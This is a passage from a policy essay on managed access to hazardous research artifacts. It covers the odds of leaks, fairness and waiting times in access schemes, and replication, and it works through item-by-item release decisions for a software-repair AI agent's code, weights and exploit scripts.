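Anyone with a copy of a restricted file can leak it, deliberately or by accident. If each of *n* approved users has an independent chance *q* of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each of 50 users has a 1% chance of leaking their copy each year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% in the first year and 92% over five years. The 1% is only a guess because real leak rates are hard to find, but the chance of a leak grows quickly with the number of copies. It is safer to let approved users work on a server that the host controls, as the upper Biosecurity Data Levels require. If the host can only hand out copies, it should expect managed access to delay a leak by a few years.

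Keeping the number of users small reduces leaks but makes access less fair. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lets approved biologists get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. It is open only to "select institutions" that have service agreements with OpenAI, which also considers their safety and security controls. Poorer institutions may struggle to meet either condition, and a service agreement is weak evidence of whether a laboratory is trustworthy. Wybitul's scheme would similarly favour people with a recognised employer, an inequity Wybitul acknowledges.

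NTI, the security organisation that published Carter and Butchello's report, asks for "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria" and for easy access through APIs. If the criteria were published, a small laboratory would at least know what it had to do. A larger institution could vouch for the laboratory, but the laboratory would then depend on a possible competitor.

### Waiting times and refusals

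Hardly any figures show how well managed access works for hazardous research. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences in its biological models, says reviews may take up to 30 days. It gives no average review time or refusal rate. Microsoft's account of the IBBIS scheme has no figures for requests, refusals or waiting times.

Schemes that protect people's privacy are older and publish more. NCSES's *2025 SAP Annual Report* counts 317 applications for confidential US government data in 2025, and 1,191 since the system opened in December 2022. ICGC ARGO (2026), an international cancer genomics project, says its access committee has supported close to 6,000 research projects in 38 countries over 15 years, or about 400 a year. Managed access can evidently handle hundreds of cases a year. But a count of applications doesn't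 show how many failed, and neither count includes researchers who never applied because they expected a refusal or couldn't wait. Any access committee could safely publish its refusal rates and waiting times, since they reveal nothing about the hazardous material.

Waiting times also depend on when the work arrives. The 500 reviews in the worked example take 2,500 hours, which two people can manage in a year. But if all 500 artifacts arrive at a single conference deadline, those two reviewers, working 35 hours a week, will need about 36 weeks. Finishing in eight weeks would take nine reviewers. A conference would also have to decide what happens to artifacts still in the queue when the proceedings come out. It seems right to publish them by default, except for the few that might help someone cause mass casualties.

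### Replication and public items

Controlled access should let outsiders check a result without giving everyone the capability, but access alone doesn't produce replications. In a pilot study, Navaie looked at ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and one person coded it, but the finding suggests that few people check such claims even without special barriers. Navaie proposes using a lottery to select some of the most important claims for independent checking, so that authors can't predict which ones will be checked.

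Non-disclosure terms can also prevent a scientist who finds an error in restricted data from explaining it in public, because the explanation might reveal the data. The agreement should therefore guarantee the right to report whether the result held up, even if the supporting details go only to other approved users. It would also help if a study's authors didn't control access to its data. IBBIS is listed as an affiliation on the follow-up study, so an outsider who wants to check that study has to apply to an organisation connected with it.

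Restricting items that are already public usually achieves little. Reviewers should search for public equivalents before they spend five hours on an artifact, and again at each review date in case someone has published one since. A collection of public items can still deserve protection if the selection is valuable, as with a list of the few methods that work. GitHub's login requirement may also slow the spread of an exploit that is available elsewhere, but only among people who don't search much for it.

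### The software-repair agent, item by item

All the group's artifacts are about flaws in software, so the quick check would send every one of them to review on subject alone. The reviewers should consider them together because the recipe and the tests are more useful in combination. Suppose they find that the agent is good at repairing known flaws but rarely discovers new ones, and that comparable agents are already public. A reasonable decision would then be:

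| Item | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Publish, including the agent's failures | It contains the evidence for the claims |
| Agent code | Publish | Attackers could soon write a basic version, and maintainers may not have time to |
| Tool schema | Publish | It contains little that a programmer couldn't guess |
| Weights | Managed access at first | Nobody can recall them |
| Training recipe | Same as the weights, with an outline in the paper | Others could use it to retrain a public model |
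| Checks that repaired programs still work | Publish | They are ordinary software tests |
| Scripts that trigger the flaws | Managed access until most users have the repairs | They contain working attacks |

The group should run an experiment to decide when to release the weights. It can run the published agent code with its own model and with the best open model, and compare how often each finds and exploits flaws. It should repeat the comparison after fine-tuning both models for attack, since an attacker would fine-tune them too. If the group's model is hardly better, the weights and the recipe would give attackers little extra help, and the group can release both immediately. If it is much better, maintainers and outside testers should get the model first, and the group should repeat the comparison every six months as open models improve.

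If the group withholds the weights, it also has to withhold the training recipe, because withholding the weights alone would delay only people who can't afford the training. Withholding the recipe makes the paper harder to reproduce, so the group should give vetted replicators the full recipe and publish a hash of it. It should also publish a hash of the scripts so it can show later that it didn't change them after announcing its success rate.

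A ban on ready-to-run code would have produced nearly the opposite result, withholding the agent code and the ordinary checks but releasing the full recipe.

If the agent turned out to be good at finding unknown flaws in widely used software, the group should delay the code too and let maintainers run the agent on their own programs first, for perhaps 90 days, with more time for those still making repairs. A university group may not have the staff to vet applicants for years, and software has no obvious equivalent of the IBBIS scheme for it to join. The group could publish the scripts once the repairs are in use, but it would need to find a host for the weights, or choose between releasing them to everyone and keeping them to itself.
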